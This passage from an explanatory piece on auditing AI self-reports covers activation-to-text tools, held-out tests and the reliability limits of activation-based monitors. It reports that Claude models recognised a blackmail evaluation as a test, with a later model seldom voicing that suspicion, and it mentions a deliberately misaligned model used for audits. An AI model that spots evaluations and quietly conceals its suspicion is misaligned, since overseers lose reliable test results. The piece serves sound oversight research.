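The experiment also covers only one kind of state, preferences based on five weights. To extend a result from preferences to uncertainty, researchers would need to show that reports of uncertainty also depend on whatever makes the model uncertain. Lindsey found that the best layer for planting a concept in Claude varied between introspective tasks, which suggests that several mechanisms may be involved. For pain or desire, researchers would first have to agree on what behaviour the state should cause.

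### When new tools make a state readable

It may become possible to check states that nobody can check today. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

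Because the tool isn't limited to a list of states chosen in advance, it can reveal ones that nobody thought to look for. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could help rebuild an activation and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they used other methods to check the examples they present. In their tests, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than agents without it.

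Such tools let auditors test earlier extrapolations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually remarked that Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail scenario was a test, so an auditor might have concluded that Claude models generally say so when they suspect a test. But Opus 4.6 almost never mentioned its suspicions in most of the 16 evaluations. The extrapolation may have failed because the model was different or because the evaluations were.

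Auditors can write down how accurately they expect a model to report states they can't yet check, and keep the model and the conversations. When a tool makes one of those states readable, they can rerun the model and score the prediction. Nobody could have tuned the test to that state beforehand, so it serves as a held-out kind of state.

Researchers can check the tool's descriptions only for states they can read in another way, so trusting it on other states is another extrapolation. The describing model also starts as a copy of the model under study and might share some of its blind spots. Even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimated rate of a rare state. Suppose the tool detects 80% of real suspicions and wrongly reports suspicion in 3% of other cases. If it reported suspicion in 26% of all cases, the true rate would be about 30%, but if it reported suspicion in 5%, the true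 rate would be only about 2.6%.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic was already running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a tool's description of a model's activations contradicts the model's report about itself, auditors therefore have a reason to investigate with other methods, but can't yet assume that the report is wrong.
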